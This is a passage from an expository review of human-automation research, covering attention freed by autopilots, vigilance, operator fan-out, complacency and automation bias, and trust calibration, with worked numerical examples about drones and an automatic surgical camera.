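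Some of the improvement came from better steering rather than freed attention, because steering supported the search and mistakes in it made bunkers harder to find. Pilots who steered by hand strayed from the direct line, so only 73 per cent of the bunkers came into the camera's view with one drone and 68 per cent with two. The autopilot flew straight over all of them. Among bunkers that appeared on the screen, detection rose from 76 to 92 per cent with one drone, an only marginally significant difference, and from 52 to 79 per cent with two, a clearer one. Better steering therefore accounts for roughly 19 of the 35 percentage points gained with one drone and 12 of the 39 gained with two. The rest presumably came from freed attention.

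Sound alerts helped pilots monitor the gauges, as they had helped with the map in the robot experiment. Pilots took about half as long to notice failures with one drone and about a third as long with two. But the alerts didn't help them find bunkers. The percentages found were lower than with no help, though the difference could have been chance. So in both experiments, an alert improved the task it was designed for but had no measurable effect on the visual search done at the same time.

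Wickens and colleagues also checked how well total demand alone, with no allowance for conflict, predicted the results. Across the six combinations of condition and number of drones, total demand correlated at 0.93 with the share of bunkers found and 0.96 with how often pilots asked to see their instructions again. It predicted performance on the gauges poorly, correlating at 0.49 with failures detected and 0.18 with the time taken. This makes sense because a simple sum doesn't account for the advantage of hearing an alarm over looking for one. Six data points are very few, but they suggest that the calculation needs both demand and conflict.

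Relief didn't improve every task. The pilots answered the question about each building, the most important part of the mission, about as fast and as accurately in all three conditions. Wickens and colleagues think the pilots protected this task and let other work suffer when they were busy. An operator who already gives the primary task the attention it needs will make few errors there for automation to remove. The benefit then appears in the tasks the operator had been neglecting, and a study that measures only the primary task will miss it.

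### What differed between the experiments

The driving and flying experiments both used a joystick, and the movements were easy in both. The drone held its altitude and speed by itself, and it kept going straight if the pilot let go of the stick.

Navigation made the flying hard. The pilot had to remember coordinates, find them on a map, judge the drone's position and work out a heading, then repeat part of this after every detour to inspect a bunker. This work is visual and spatial, like the search. The autopilot removed much of it, and pilots with one drone called up their instructions 1.5 times per leg instead of 2.9. Taylor's students only had to follow a route drawn on the screen, so automating the driving could relieve them of little work.

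The two groups also differed in what else they had to watch. After automation took over the driving, the students still had a map that could change ten times a minute. The pilots had four slow-changing gauges, with at most one failure in a leg of five to eight minutes, and could spend most of the time they saved looking at the camera image.

The results may also differ because the pilots had flight experience and competed for small cash prizes, whereas the students were ordinary undergraduates. The groups of 12 pilots were also small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the simplest reading is that the two experiments agree. Relief improves another task when manual control was using up something that task needed more of, and we can't tell what that was from a description such as "driving". Making the navigation harder or easier in the same simulator, with everything else unchanged,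 would test this directly.

By this reasoning, an automatic surgical camera is a promising case, because placing the camera by hand takes the surgeon's eyes, spatial judgement and hands, all of which the operation also needs.

### When there is too little to do

Taking away too much of a supervisor's work can make performance worse. People who watch for rare events detect them more slowly and miss more of them as time passes, sometimes within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and their explanations for it fall into two groups.

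According to underload theories, the work is so dull that people's arousal drops or their minds wander. According to overload theories, people run out of attention because watching for rare events is tiring. They rate it as demanding and stressful, and do worse at it when it is made harder. Giving a bored supervisor an extra task should therefore help if the problem is underload and hurt if it is overload.

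Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested this with 117 people who watched a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car. A car passed in the opposite lane about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 cars crossed the centre line. Participants had to press a key when they saw a car cross. A third did only this. For the others, a recorded voice also asked eight yes-or-no questions during the drive, either on general knowledge ("Is January the first month of the year") or about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55.

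Across all three groups, people caught 98.7 per cent of the dangerous cars in the first quarter of the drive and 93.8 per cent in the last. Their responses slowed from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds.

| Extra task | Dangerous cars detected |
|---|---|
| None | 94.5% |
| Questions about the road | 94.5% |
| General knowledge questions | 98.0% |

General knowledge questions helped, which counts against a pure overload theory. But questions about the road didn't help at all, even though they should be at least as engaging, and a pure underload theory can't easily explain that. Mishler and Chen's explanation combines the two theories. They propose that both kinds of question made people more alert, but answering one about a road sign required looking away from the oncoming cars, which cancelled the benefit. Multiple resource theory would predict the same result.

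The effect amounts to two or three more cars out of 68, and the questions made no detectable difference to response times. The conditions were also about as favorable to an extra task as they could be, with only eight questions in 45 minutes, none coinciding with a dangerous car, and all answered aloud. Mishler and Chen point out that the extra tasks that worsened vigilance in earlier studies tended to be continuous, load working memory and overlap with the watching. Texting while driving is much more like those tasks.

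A surgeon with an automatic camera still has both hands occupied, so underload is probably a smaller danger than it is for a driver whose car does nearly all the driving. The risk grows as automation takes over more of the job.

### What drivers do with the attention

A driver who isn't steering can watch the road more carefully, or pick up a phone. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023), 30 people commuted for six to eight weeks in a car that could steer and control its own speed on the motorway while they supervised. Cameras recorded them. On most days they could use the automation whenever they liked, but on one random day each week the researchers told them to leave it off.

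When drivers were free to choose, they texted more and did more side activities in total with the automation on than when they chose to drive by hand. But compared with the days when automation was forbidden, only listening to the radio was reliably more common.

The likely reason is that drivers chose when to use the automation. They used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, when people also put their phones down. Comparing automated with manual driving on the days when drivers had a choice therefore compares easy stretches of road with hard ones. On the days when automation was forbidden, drivers drove both kinds of stretch manually, and apparently they still texted on the easy ones. Signs of tiredness were also higher with automation than when drivers chose to drive manually, but no different from the days when automation was forbidden.

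This is only partly reassuring about the average driver. With 30 drivers, a moderate increase in texting could have gone undetected. The drivers also knew they were being filmed. Over the weeks, the cars issued more and more warnings about hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, which Cooper and colleagues read as a sign that drivers were becoming more relaxed about supervising. Some drivers got several warnings a minute and treated them as a nuisance to silence with a touch of the wheel.

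The same amount of texting also doesn't carry the same risk with and without automation. A driver who looks down for five seconds while steering by hand may drift out of the lane. With the automation on, the car will usually hold the lane, but the driver may not notice when it doesn't. Crash rates could show which is worse, but simply comparing crashes per mile with and without automation would have the same problem as the texting figures. If drivers turn the automation on when the road is easy, it will look safer than it is.

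### More machines for the same person

Employers often decide how operators use the attention that automation frees. When Wickens and colleagues wrote their report, a four-person team ran each of the US Army's drones, with one member flying it and another working the camera. The Army intended to merge those two jobs and then have the same person control several drones. In civilian aviation, ASSURE (2021), a research alliance of universities working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, studied what one person must be able to do to supervise several drones in the national airspace.

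The drone experiment gives an idea of what this does to errors. Suppose that every drone passes ten hidden bunkers.

| | Bunkers passed | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone, flown by hand | 10 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| One drone, autopilot | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Two drones, autopilot | 20 | 15.8 | 4.2 |

The autopilot cuts the number of missed bunkers from about four to one, and adding a second drone brings it back to four. The pilot now finds nearly three times as many bunkers as at the start, which is a large improvement if the aim is to find as many as possible. But if each missed bunker endangers a convoy that will use the road, adding the second drone cancels the whole gain in safety.

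How many machines can one person manage? Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, discuss efforts to model this limit for drones. The simplest model in the field is a formula for what researchers call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore it to that level. Suppose a drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention. While it flies alone, the operator has time to spend one minute on each of four other drones, so fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is 4 / 1 + 1 = 5. If a better autopilot lets each drone fly alone for eight minutes, fan-out rises to nine.

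The formula shows why automation encourages giving each person more machines, but it's a poor guide to how many a person should have. Five drones that each need one minute in every five take up all of the operator's time, leaving none for a primary task. If searching for targets takes half of the operator's time, the other half is enough for only two drones.

The formula also assumes that the operator can start helping a drone at once. As with any switch between tasks, the operator first has to work out what the drone is doing. If that takes another 20 seconds, fan-out drops from five to four. And because the formula uses averages, it doesn't account for the fact that several drones sometimes need help at the same time, perhaps because they have flown into the same bad weather, and all but one have to wait.

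Fan-out's most serious weakness is that it doesn't count errors. It depends on what level of performance people choose to accept, and a lower standard lengthens neglect time and so raises fan-out. A drone that fails without anyone noticing looks the same as one that needs no attention. An organisation that sets its staffing by fan-out could easily add machines until the operator misses more than they did before the automation was introduced.

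The same calculation applies to a programmer who supervises several software agents, programs that write and test code largely on their own. Suppose that in every 20 minutes of work, an agent makes ten routine requests for permission, each taking 30 seconds to answer, and then produces code that takes five minutes to review. That is ten minutes of interaction for 20 minutes of neglect, so the programmer can run three agents. If software approves the routine requests, the interaction falls to five minutes and fan-out rises to five. But a programmer who takes on all five agents spends the whole of each hour reviewing code, up from half an hour. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of approvals saved and the length of time that agents run unattended are poor measures of errors. A test of whether automatic approval reduces errors would have to count the faults that got through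 review and the harmful actions that the software approved but a person would have refused.

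## Missed failures in the automated task

A drone operator who steers by hand notices a drift off the route because correcting it is part of the job. The operator watches the map to see how each movement of the stick changes the drone's position. Once an autopilot steers, the operator no longer has that reason to look, and notices a drift only after deciding to check, when an alarm goes off, or when the drone ends up somewhere obviously wrong.

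*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a fatal example. An Eastern Airlines jet crashed in clear weather because the crew, busy with a warning light, didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. Someone flying by hand could hardly have given the light so much attention without noticing the loss of height.

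### Attention goes to the manual task

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency, or checking the automation too rarely, as a shift of attention towards the tasks the person still does by hand. Trust in the automation encourages this shift, but a busy operator may also neglect a system they distrust.

Some of this neglect is sensible. Suppose that an autopilot fault becomes dangerous after 20 seconds. An operator who looks at the map every 20 seconds can catch every fault, one who looks every minute can catch a third of them, and one who looks every two minutes can catch a sixth. But looking every 20 seconds means 1,440 looks in an eight-hour day, and each one takes attention from the camera image. If the autopilot fails once a month, few people would want the operator to check that often.

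A missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Merritt and colleagues note that researchers often infer complacency from the miss itself, which is somewhat circular if complacency is supposed to explain the miss. Researchers can instead compare how often a person checks the automation with how often they should, but this requires estimating how often the automation fails, how much harm a failure does, and how much time and effort each check takes.

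Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence of the problem in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). They had 24 people without flight training use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery over four 30-minute sessions. The participants did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand, while automation detected and corrected engine malfunctions. They were supposed to notice and correct any malfunctions the automation missed.

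The automation's reliability stayed constant for one group, at 87.5 per cent for some participants and about 56 per cent for others. For the other group, it switched between these levels every ten minutes.

| How participants monitored the engines | Malfunctions they detected |
|---|---|
| By hand, without automation | just over 70% |
| With automation of changing reliability | 82% of those the automation missed |
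| With automation of constant reliability | 33% of those the automation missed |

People backing up automation whose reliability stayed constant caught fewer than half as many of the malfunctions it missed as they had caught when monitoring by hand. When monitoring the engines was their only task, it no longer mattered whether the reliability was constant or changing. The malfunctions were therefore not too hard to see, and people missed them because they had manual work to do as well as automation to monitor, not because of the automation alone.

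A surgeon with an automatic camera still has to control the instruments, and so is closer to the participants with three tasks than to those who only watched the engines. The experiment exaggerates how often automation fails, since even the more reliable version missed one malfunction in eight. The benefit of changing reliability would also be hard to apply in surgery, because the camera would have to get worse every ten minutes to keep the surgeon alert.

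Several eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review found that people who missed failures looked less at the automated task. Putting the task where the operator is already looking may not prevent this complacency. It persisted when two groups of researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, and people can have a display in front of them and still attend to something else.

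The surgeon's case may be easier in one respect, because a camera that swings away from the needle disrupts the primary task and the surgeon can't miss it. Failures that leave the primary task looking normal are more worrying. If the camera follows the right hand perfectly while the instrument in the left hand rests against a blood vessel just outside the picture, the surgeon has little reason to suspect anything.

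### Looking without noticing

A person can also check the automation and still miss the failure. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to work out the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

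One group of 14 students had no aid. The second group got an automatic diagnosis, and the third also got a list of actions to take. For the fourth group, the aid also carried out the actions once the student approved. All three aids supported the primary task.

While the aids worked, students who had one chose the correct repair first almost every time, compared with 91 per cent of the time for students without one. The group with the most automated aid took 21 seconds to identify a fault, and the other two aided groups took about 28. Its memory for the carbon dioxide readings improved as soon as it got the aid, whereas the other aided groups improved more slowly and the unaided group hardly at all. None of the aids made students detectably faster at clicking on the icon, so relieving them of work again helped with one task but not another.

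After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one.

| Help the student received | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, with actions carried out on approval | 5 of 14 |

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without properly weighing other evidence. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, whereas those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

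People who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis might have noticed the contradictory evidence and decided to believe the aid anyway. Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had skipped part of the check, and four had opened all the right readings but couldn't correctly report what was in them. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradictory evidence and still followed the diagnosis, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

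These numbers are small, but they suggest that a record of what an operator opened is poor evidence that they checked it. If a rule requires the operator to open three readings before approving an action, they may click on all three without checking any of them.

Students were also more likely to skip checks that took more work. In the first experiment, they looked at 98 per cent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults but completed 91 per cent of the necessary steps for the most complex ones. Some of the complex faults looked alike until the student intervened in the system and watched how it responded. Students with the most automated aid tended to look at the readings but skip the intervention. Manzey and colleagues connect this to the aid sparing students any such actions during repairs.

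Even a careful check can miss an error that the display doesn't show. Gouraud and colleagues describe a crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France in which the pilots selected the wrong units for the descent, making it much steeper than they intended. The display showed the number but not the unit, which appeared only on the selection button.

### What practice and warnings can do

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that experts as well as beginners are prone to complacency, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias. The students in the life-support experiments are a good example. They had hours of training and passed a test on the faults, and the researchers explicitly warned them that the aid could be wrong and that they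 should check its diagnoses.

Expertise can still help. An expert may need less attention for the manual task, leaving more for the automation, and is more likely to recognise an odd reading. But over years of successful work with a reliable machine, the expert also comes to expect that checks will find nothing.

Seeing the automation fail had a clearer effect than being warned about it. In the second life-support experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid failed at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Students who saw the early failure checked more thoroughly during the two-hour sessions, looking at 97 per cent of the necessary readings compared with 92 per cent for the other group, and weren't detectably slower.

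A designer could therefore include failures in training. The trainee surgeon would practise with a camera that sometimes follows the wrong instrument and learn what that looks like. But we can't tell from the experiment how long the benefit lasts. The students met the second failure within two hours of the first, whereas a surgeon might use the camera for a year before it fails badly.

### More automation and worse failures

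Someone who does less of a task might be worse at taking over when the automation fails. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and Wickens found that as the degree of automation rose, performance improved while the automation worked but got worse when it failed. Workload tended to fall, but so did people's awareness of the situation.

Missed failures increased most clearly when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For a surgical camera, the first kind of system marks an instrument that is about to leave the view, and the second also decides where the camera should go. With the first, the surgeon still has to think about the next view and will probably notice if the mark is wrong.

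The meta-analysis shows the direction of this trade-off better than its size in practice. The experiments used different tasks and scores, so nobody can convert a pooled result into missed camera faults per hour. In one experiment, which Manzey and colleagues review, Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots who had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Some had an aid that identified where the ice was, while others had one that also recommended what to do. With either aid, pilots did better than with no aid when it was right and worse when it was wrong. A wrong aid did more harm if it recommended an action.

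*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for simulated air traffic control. Participants used automation that helped them detect aircraft on conflicting paths. When the automation missed a conflict, participants who had been using the lower degree of automation resolved it faster than those who had been using the higher degree.

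Not every experiment fits the usual pattern. In the life-support study, students were about equally likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at all three degrees of automation. But with 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used a version of the same simulation, found the reverse of the pattern. People with the most automated aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better when it stopped working.

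Manzey and colleagues suggest a reason that may be useful to designers. In the earlier experiment, the most automated aid waited for a fixed time before acting, so that the person could veto it. Approving quickly gained the person nothing, so they might as well use the time to check. In the later experiment, the repair started sooner if the student approved at once.

Another option is to give people both kinds of help. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), a study of simulated air traffic control, concludes that this could help when the more automated system fails and the simpler one still works, but could do harm if both fail. For example, a surgeon's automatic camera might come with a separate warning that an instrument is out of view. If both rely on the same software to recognise instruments, smoke in the picture could make both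 fail, and the surgeon would take the lack of a warning to mean that the instruments were in view.

### Does the trade-off exist outside the laboratory?

Researchers disagree about how far designers should rely on these results. Kaber pointed out that individual experiments on levels of automation give inconsistent results, and questioned how useful the approach is for design. Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's concerns.

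Jamieson and Skraaning doubt such predictions because they think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. In their view, researchers should study complex workplaces directly and derive design principles from what they find there, because more laboratory experiments wouldn't solve the problem.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reported that the predicted trade-offs didn't appear when professional operators worked in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied that the experiment was not a proper test of those trade-offs.

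In a proper test of the trade-off, the higher degree of automation would have to improve routine performance, since otherwise there is no benefit to weigh against a drawback. The automation would also have to fail in a way that the operators needed to notice and correct. A difficult plant emergency during which the automation works as designed would not meet this second condition. An experiment that met both conditions and still found no drawback would be strong evidence against the trade-off, at least in control rooms.

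Control room operators also have protections that laboratory participants lack, including colleagues, written procedures and alarms designed over decades. A surgeon at a console has some of these but, like the laboratory participant, has both hands busy with another task. It therefore seems reasonable to expect some trade-off with an automatic camera, but not to trust any prediction of its size.

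### When an aid is worse than none

If people rely on an aid and miss many of its failures, a sufficiently unreliable aid must do more harm than good. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose or warn. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability fell below about 70 per cent, though the true threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 84 per cent. Reliability also mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they then depended more on the aid.

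A simple calculation shows why one threshold can't fit every task. Let e be the share of events that a person gets wrong by hand. Let r be the aid's reliability and f the share of the aid's failures that the person fails to correct. If nothing goes wrong when the aid is right, the share of events that go wrong with the aid is

f × (1 − r)

and the aid breaks even when this equals e, which gives

r = 1 − e / f

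Two experiments described above provide rough values.

| Experiment | Wrong by hand (e) | Aid's failures not corrected (f) | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine malfunctions, constant reliability | 30% | 67% | 55% |
| Life-support faults | 9% | 43% | 79% |

The threshold is higher in the life-support experiment mainly because students were already good at diagnosing faults by hand. By the same arithmetic, if an expert surgeon loses sight of an instrument in 2 per cent of movements and would miss 40 per cent of an automatic camera's failures, the camera has to be right 95 per cent of the time to break even. A camera that is right nine times in ten would double the surgeon's errors, even though it is well above the 70 per cent threshold. (The surgeon's figures are invented.)

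This crude calculation leaves out false alarms and effects on other tasks, and it treats f as fixed, although people usually become more careful with an aid that often fails. But it shows how automation bias can coexist with a large improvement. The life-support aid was right 18 times out of 19, far above its break-even point. Over those 19 faults, a student would choose the wrong repair first about 1.7 times without the aid and about 0.4 times with it.

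When the aid is more reliable, its failures are rarer and people miss a larger share of them. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than they caught by hand. Gouraud and colleagues describe a similar result for simple signals, which people detected more often when the signals were more common. People who rarely find a fault check less, and may explain away an odd reading because a fault seems unlikely. They may also never have seen a failure.

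Suppose that improving an aid has this effect:

| Reliability | Failures in 1,000 events | Share missed | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 99% | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

The number of missed failures falls from 40 to about one, even though the person becomes much worse at catching them. In this example, if the aid is more than 96 per cent reliable, the person must miss fewer than 40 failures, because fewer than 40 occur. But a smaller improvement in reliability could increase the number missed. If reliability rose only from 90 to 92 per cent and the share of failures missed rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the number missed would rise from 40 to 48.

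The number of missed failures does not measure how serious each one is. A highly reliable camera might fail only in heavy bleeding, when the surgeon needs it most. An organisation may also respond to high reliability by removing a second person or an alarm that used to catch the remaining failures.

### Differences between people

Some people may be more inclined than others to leave automation unchecked. Merritt and colleagues developed a short questionnaire to measure this and gave it to 475 people online. They also asked respondents how often they would check various automated systems in imagined situations with a high workload. Answers to the questions about monitoring correlated with complacency in these situations (|r| = 0.42), accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation. But the study didn't observe anyone using automation, and people who say they would check often may not do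 so when they are busy.

An operator's ability could matter as much as their attitude. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examined whether people who are better at multitasking experience different benefits and drawbacks when they supervise imperfect automation in simulated air traffic control. Greenwell-Barnden's doctoral thesis, *Less is More* (2023), set out to test whether an operator's multitasking ability predicts how well they perform with automation that assists that ability. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues examined in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (2024) whether people who are good at spotting aircraft conflicts manually respond better when the automation misses one.

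The benefits and costs of automating the task may fall on the same people. Someone who struggles to do two things at once has the most to gain when a machine takes over one of them. But that person may also have the least attention to spare for checking the machine, and so miss more of its failures than a good multitasker would.

If this is right, an average over all operators could be misleading. Suppose that each hour automation prevents six errors by a weak multitasker but adds five missed failures, while for a strong multitasker it prevents two errors and adds one missed failure. Each operator makes one fewer error an hour, so a study that reported only total errors would show the same benefit for both. But if a missed failure is more serious than an ordinary error, the weak multitasker may be worse off with the automation and the strong one better off.

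## How trust affects use and monitoring of the automation

A drone operator with a reliable autopilot may still steer by hand, or check the map so often that they interrupt their search for targets as often as before. Researchers usually explain such behaviour by how much the operator trusts the machine. Trust does matter, but how much people say they trust the machine is a poor guide to what they do.

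### Trust that matches the machine

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who overtrust automation rely on it for things it can't do and miss its failures. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads people to give up the benefits of automation, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

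Trust can be right on average and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a surgical camera follows the instruments correctly 99 per cent of the time when the picture is clear and 60 per cent of the time in smoke, and a tenth of the operation is smoky. Its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent. A surgeon who trusts it at that level throughout will take over too often when the picture is clear and not often enough in smoke. Lee and See say trust has high specificity when it varies with the situation and with the part of the machine.

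People don't always judge each part of a system separately. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had participants monitor two drones while managing an automated collision avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted the perfectly reliable one less and used the reliable one's automation less. If surgeons react the same way, a poor warning system could lead them to switch off a good camera.

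People who tend to trust automation do not necessarily trust it too much. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people completed a questionnaire on their tendency towards complacency and then monitored automation of constant reliability. High scorers caught 53.4 per cent of its failures and low scorers only 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

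### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves, and choose manual control when their self-confidence is higher. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, report that experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant supported this account. Participants also turned to the automation when they could no longer manage the plant by hand, for instance during faults, even though it wasn't very reliable.

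On this account, two people who trust an autopilot equally may use it differently. A novice who doubts their own steering will leave it on, while an experienced pilot will turn it off. Calibrated trust is not enough for a good decision, because people can also misjudge their own ability. For example, a pilot may know that the autopilot holds the route 95 per cent of the time, but believe that they hold it 98 per cent of the time when they actually manage 90. That pilot will steer by hand and do worse than the autopilot.

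When the automated task is a secondary one, comparing manual and automatic performance on it also leaves out the effect on the main task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surgeon frames the picture well in 97 of 100 camera movements and the automatic camera does so in 95. A surgeon who takes over on that basis is right about both figures. But if moving the camera by hand also causes four mistakes with the instruments, and supervising the automatic camera causes one, then manual control leads to seven errors in total and automation to six. To choose well, the surgeon would have to know how the camera work affects the stitching, which is much harder to notice than a badly framed picture.

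### What people report and what they do

Lee and See give several reasons why people who trust a machine may not rely on it. An operator may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A very busy operator may also rely on a machine they distrust, because nobody else can do the task.

The best evidence on the size of the gap between trust and use is a review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*. Across people, the average correlation between trusting automation and depending on it was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. A manufacturer that improved its camera and then surveyed surgeons about trust would probably overestimate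 how much their behaviour had changed.

(An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation*, pooled 30 studies of what builds trust, which is a different question.)

Trust may affect how people monitor the automation more than whether they turn it on. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and distinguished three grounds for trust: how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers built it for. People with more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. The other two grounds showed no such relationship. This fits the idea that overtrust leads to missed failures, but a correlation can't show that trust caused people to look less often.

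### Seventeen Army aviators

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study of how trust relates to the use of automation. Seventeen Army aviators, with an average of about 2,200 flight hours, each did four trials of about five minutes on the laboratory's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They could turn on automation for any of the four subtasks at any time, and a prompt suggested it when their performance fell too low. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

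Before the aviators started, they answered a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology, and after every trial they answered another about this particular automation. The software recorded how long they left the automation on.

A 10 per cent increase in use of the automation was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. If the relationship is linear, going from no automation to constant automation would add about 11 points. But aviators who used the automation more did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues think these aviators kept monitoring it even while it worked well. If so, checking the automation took up some of the effort it saved.

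Neither questionnaire predicted how much an aviator used the automation. People who generally trusted technology did report more trust in this system, so the answers were not just noise. Use varied with the task. Out of 68 trials, aviators chose to automate fuel management in 59, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. Fuel management and tracking need constant adjustment, whereas the other two mostly need a response when something happens. Aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

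The study can't show that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation across individuals has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Repeating the second questionnaire after each trial helps somewhat but doesn't add participants. The aviators could also turn the automation on and off at will. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes this arrangement from static automation, where trust is one of several things that affect how much people depend on the machine. Still, Patton and Wickens found a low correlation across many studies, so the Army result is probably not a fluke of a small sample.

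The improvement in scores is also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use more or less automation. An aviator who was alert in one trial might have managed both the tasks and the automation panel better. The prompts could distort the result in the other direction, since they appeared when an aviator was doing badly and so linked automation with poor performance. If the score counted the automation's work, part of the gain may only mean that the automation did its subtask better than the aviator would have. That would be a real benefit, but not evidence that the aviator did anything else better.

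The automation's reliability had no detectable effect on how much the aviators used it, which is odd if their trust was calibrated. At 70 per cent reliability, it was close to the level below which Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid does more harm than good. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels of reliability good enough. The aviators may also have been unable to tell the two levels apart in five minutes while doing four tasks at once.

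### Why other studies find a strong link

Some studies report correlations that seem to contradict this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) examined people who received advice from an AI system and regularly reported how much they trusted it. Their trust correlated with how often they accepted the advice, at between 0.80 and 0.95. People accepted too much of the advice when their trust was high and too little when it was low.

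These correlations are so high partly because the researchers grouped all the interactions by trust level and compared the averages. Suppose that people accept advice 50 per cent of the time when they rate their trust at 4, 55 per cent at 6 and 60 per cent at 8. The averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1, but someone's rating is still a poor predictor of whether they will accept the next piece of advice. Trust can therefore shift behaviour reliably across thousands of decisions but barely help to predict what one surgeon will do in a single case.

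How a study measures reliance also matters. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people supervising a robot rated both their trust and their reliance, and the ratings followed the line

reliance = 0.63 × trust + 3.27

This shows that people who say they trust the robot also say they rely on it. The Army study was a more demanding test because it compared what aviators said with what they did.

### When a robot should ask for help

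Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used a model that accounts for the supervisor's trust to decide when a robot should act alone. Eleven college students supervised a robot arm that collected items from grocery shelves, while using a mouse to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. The robot succeeded in 96 per cent of easy collections and 75 per cent of hard ones, where an obstacle was in the way. Sometimes it stopped and asked the student to collect the item with a joystick. Otherwise, the student could let it continue or take over.

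After each collection, the students rated their trust on an 11-point scale. In the model that the researchers fitted to these ratings, trust after a collection is 0.92 times the previous trust, plus an amount that depends on what happened. Starting from a trust of 7, a hard collection has these effects:

| What happened | Amount added | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 0.78 | 7.2 |
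| The robot asked for help | 0.52 | 7.0 |
| The student interrupted | −0.12 | 6.3 |
| The robot failed | −0.43 | 6.0 |

One failure by the automation lowers the operator's trust by about one point, and it takes four successes in a row to restore it. Trust barely drops when the automation asks for help.

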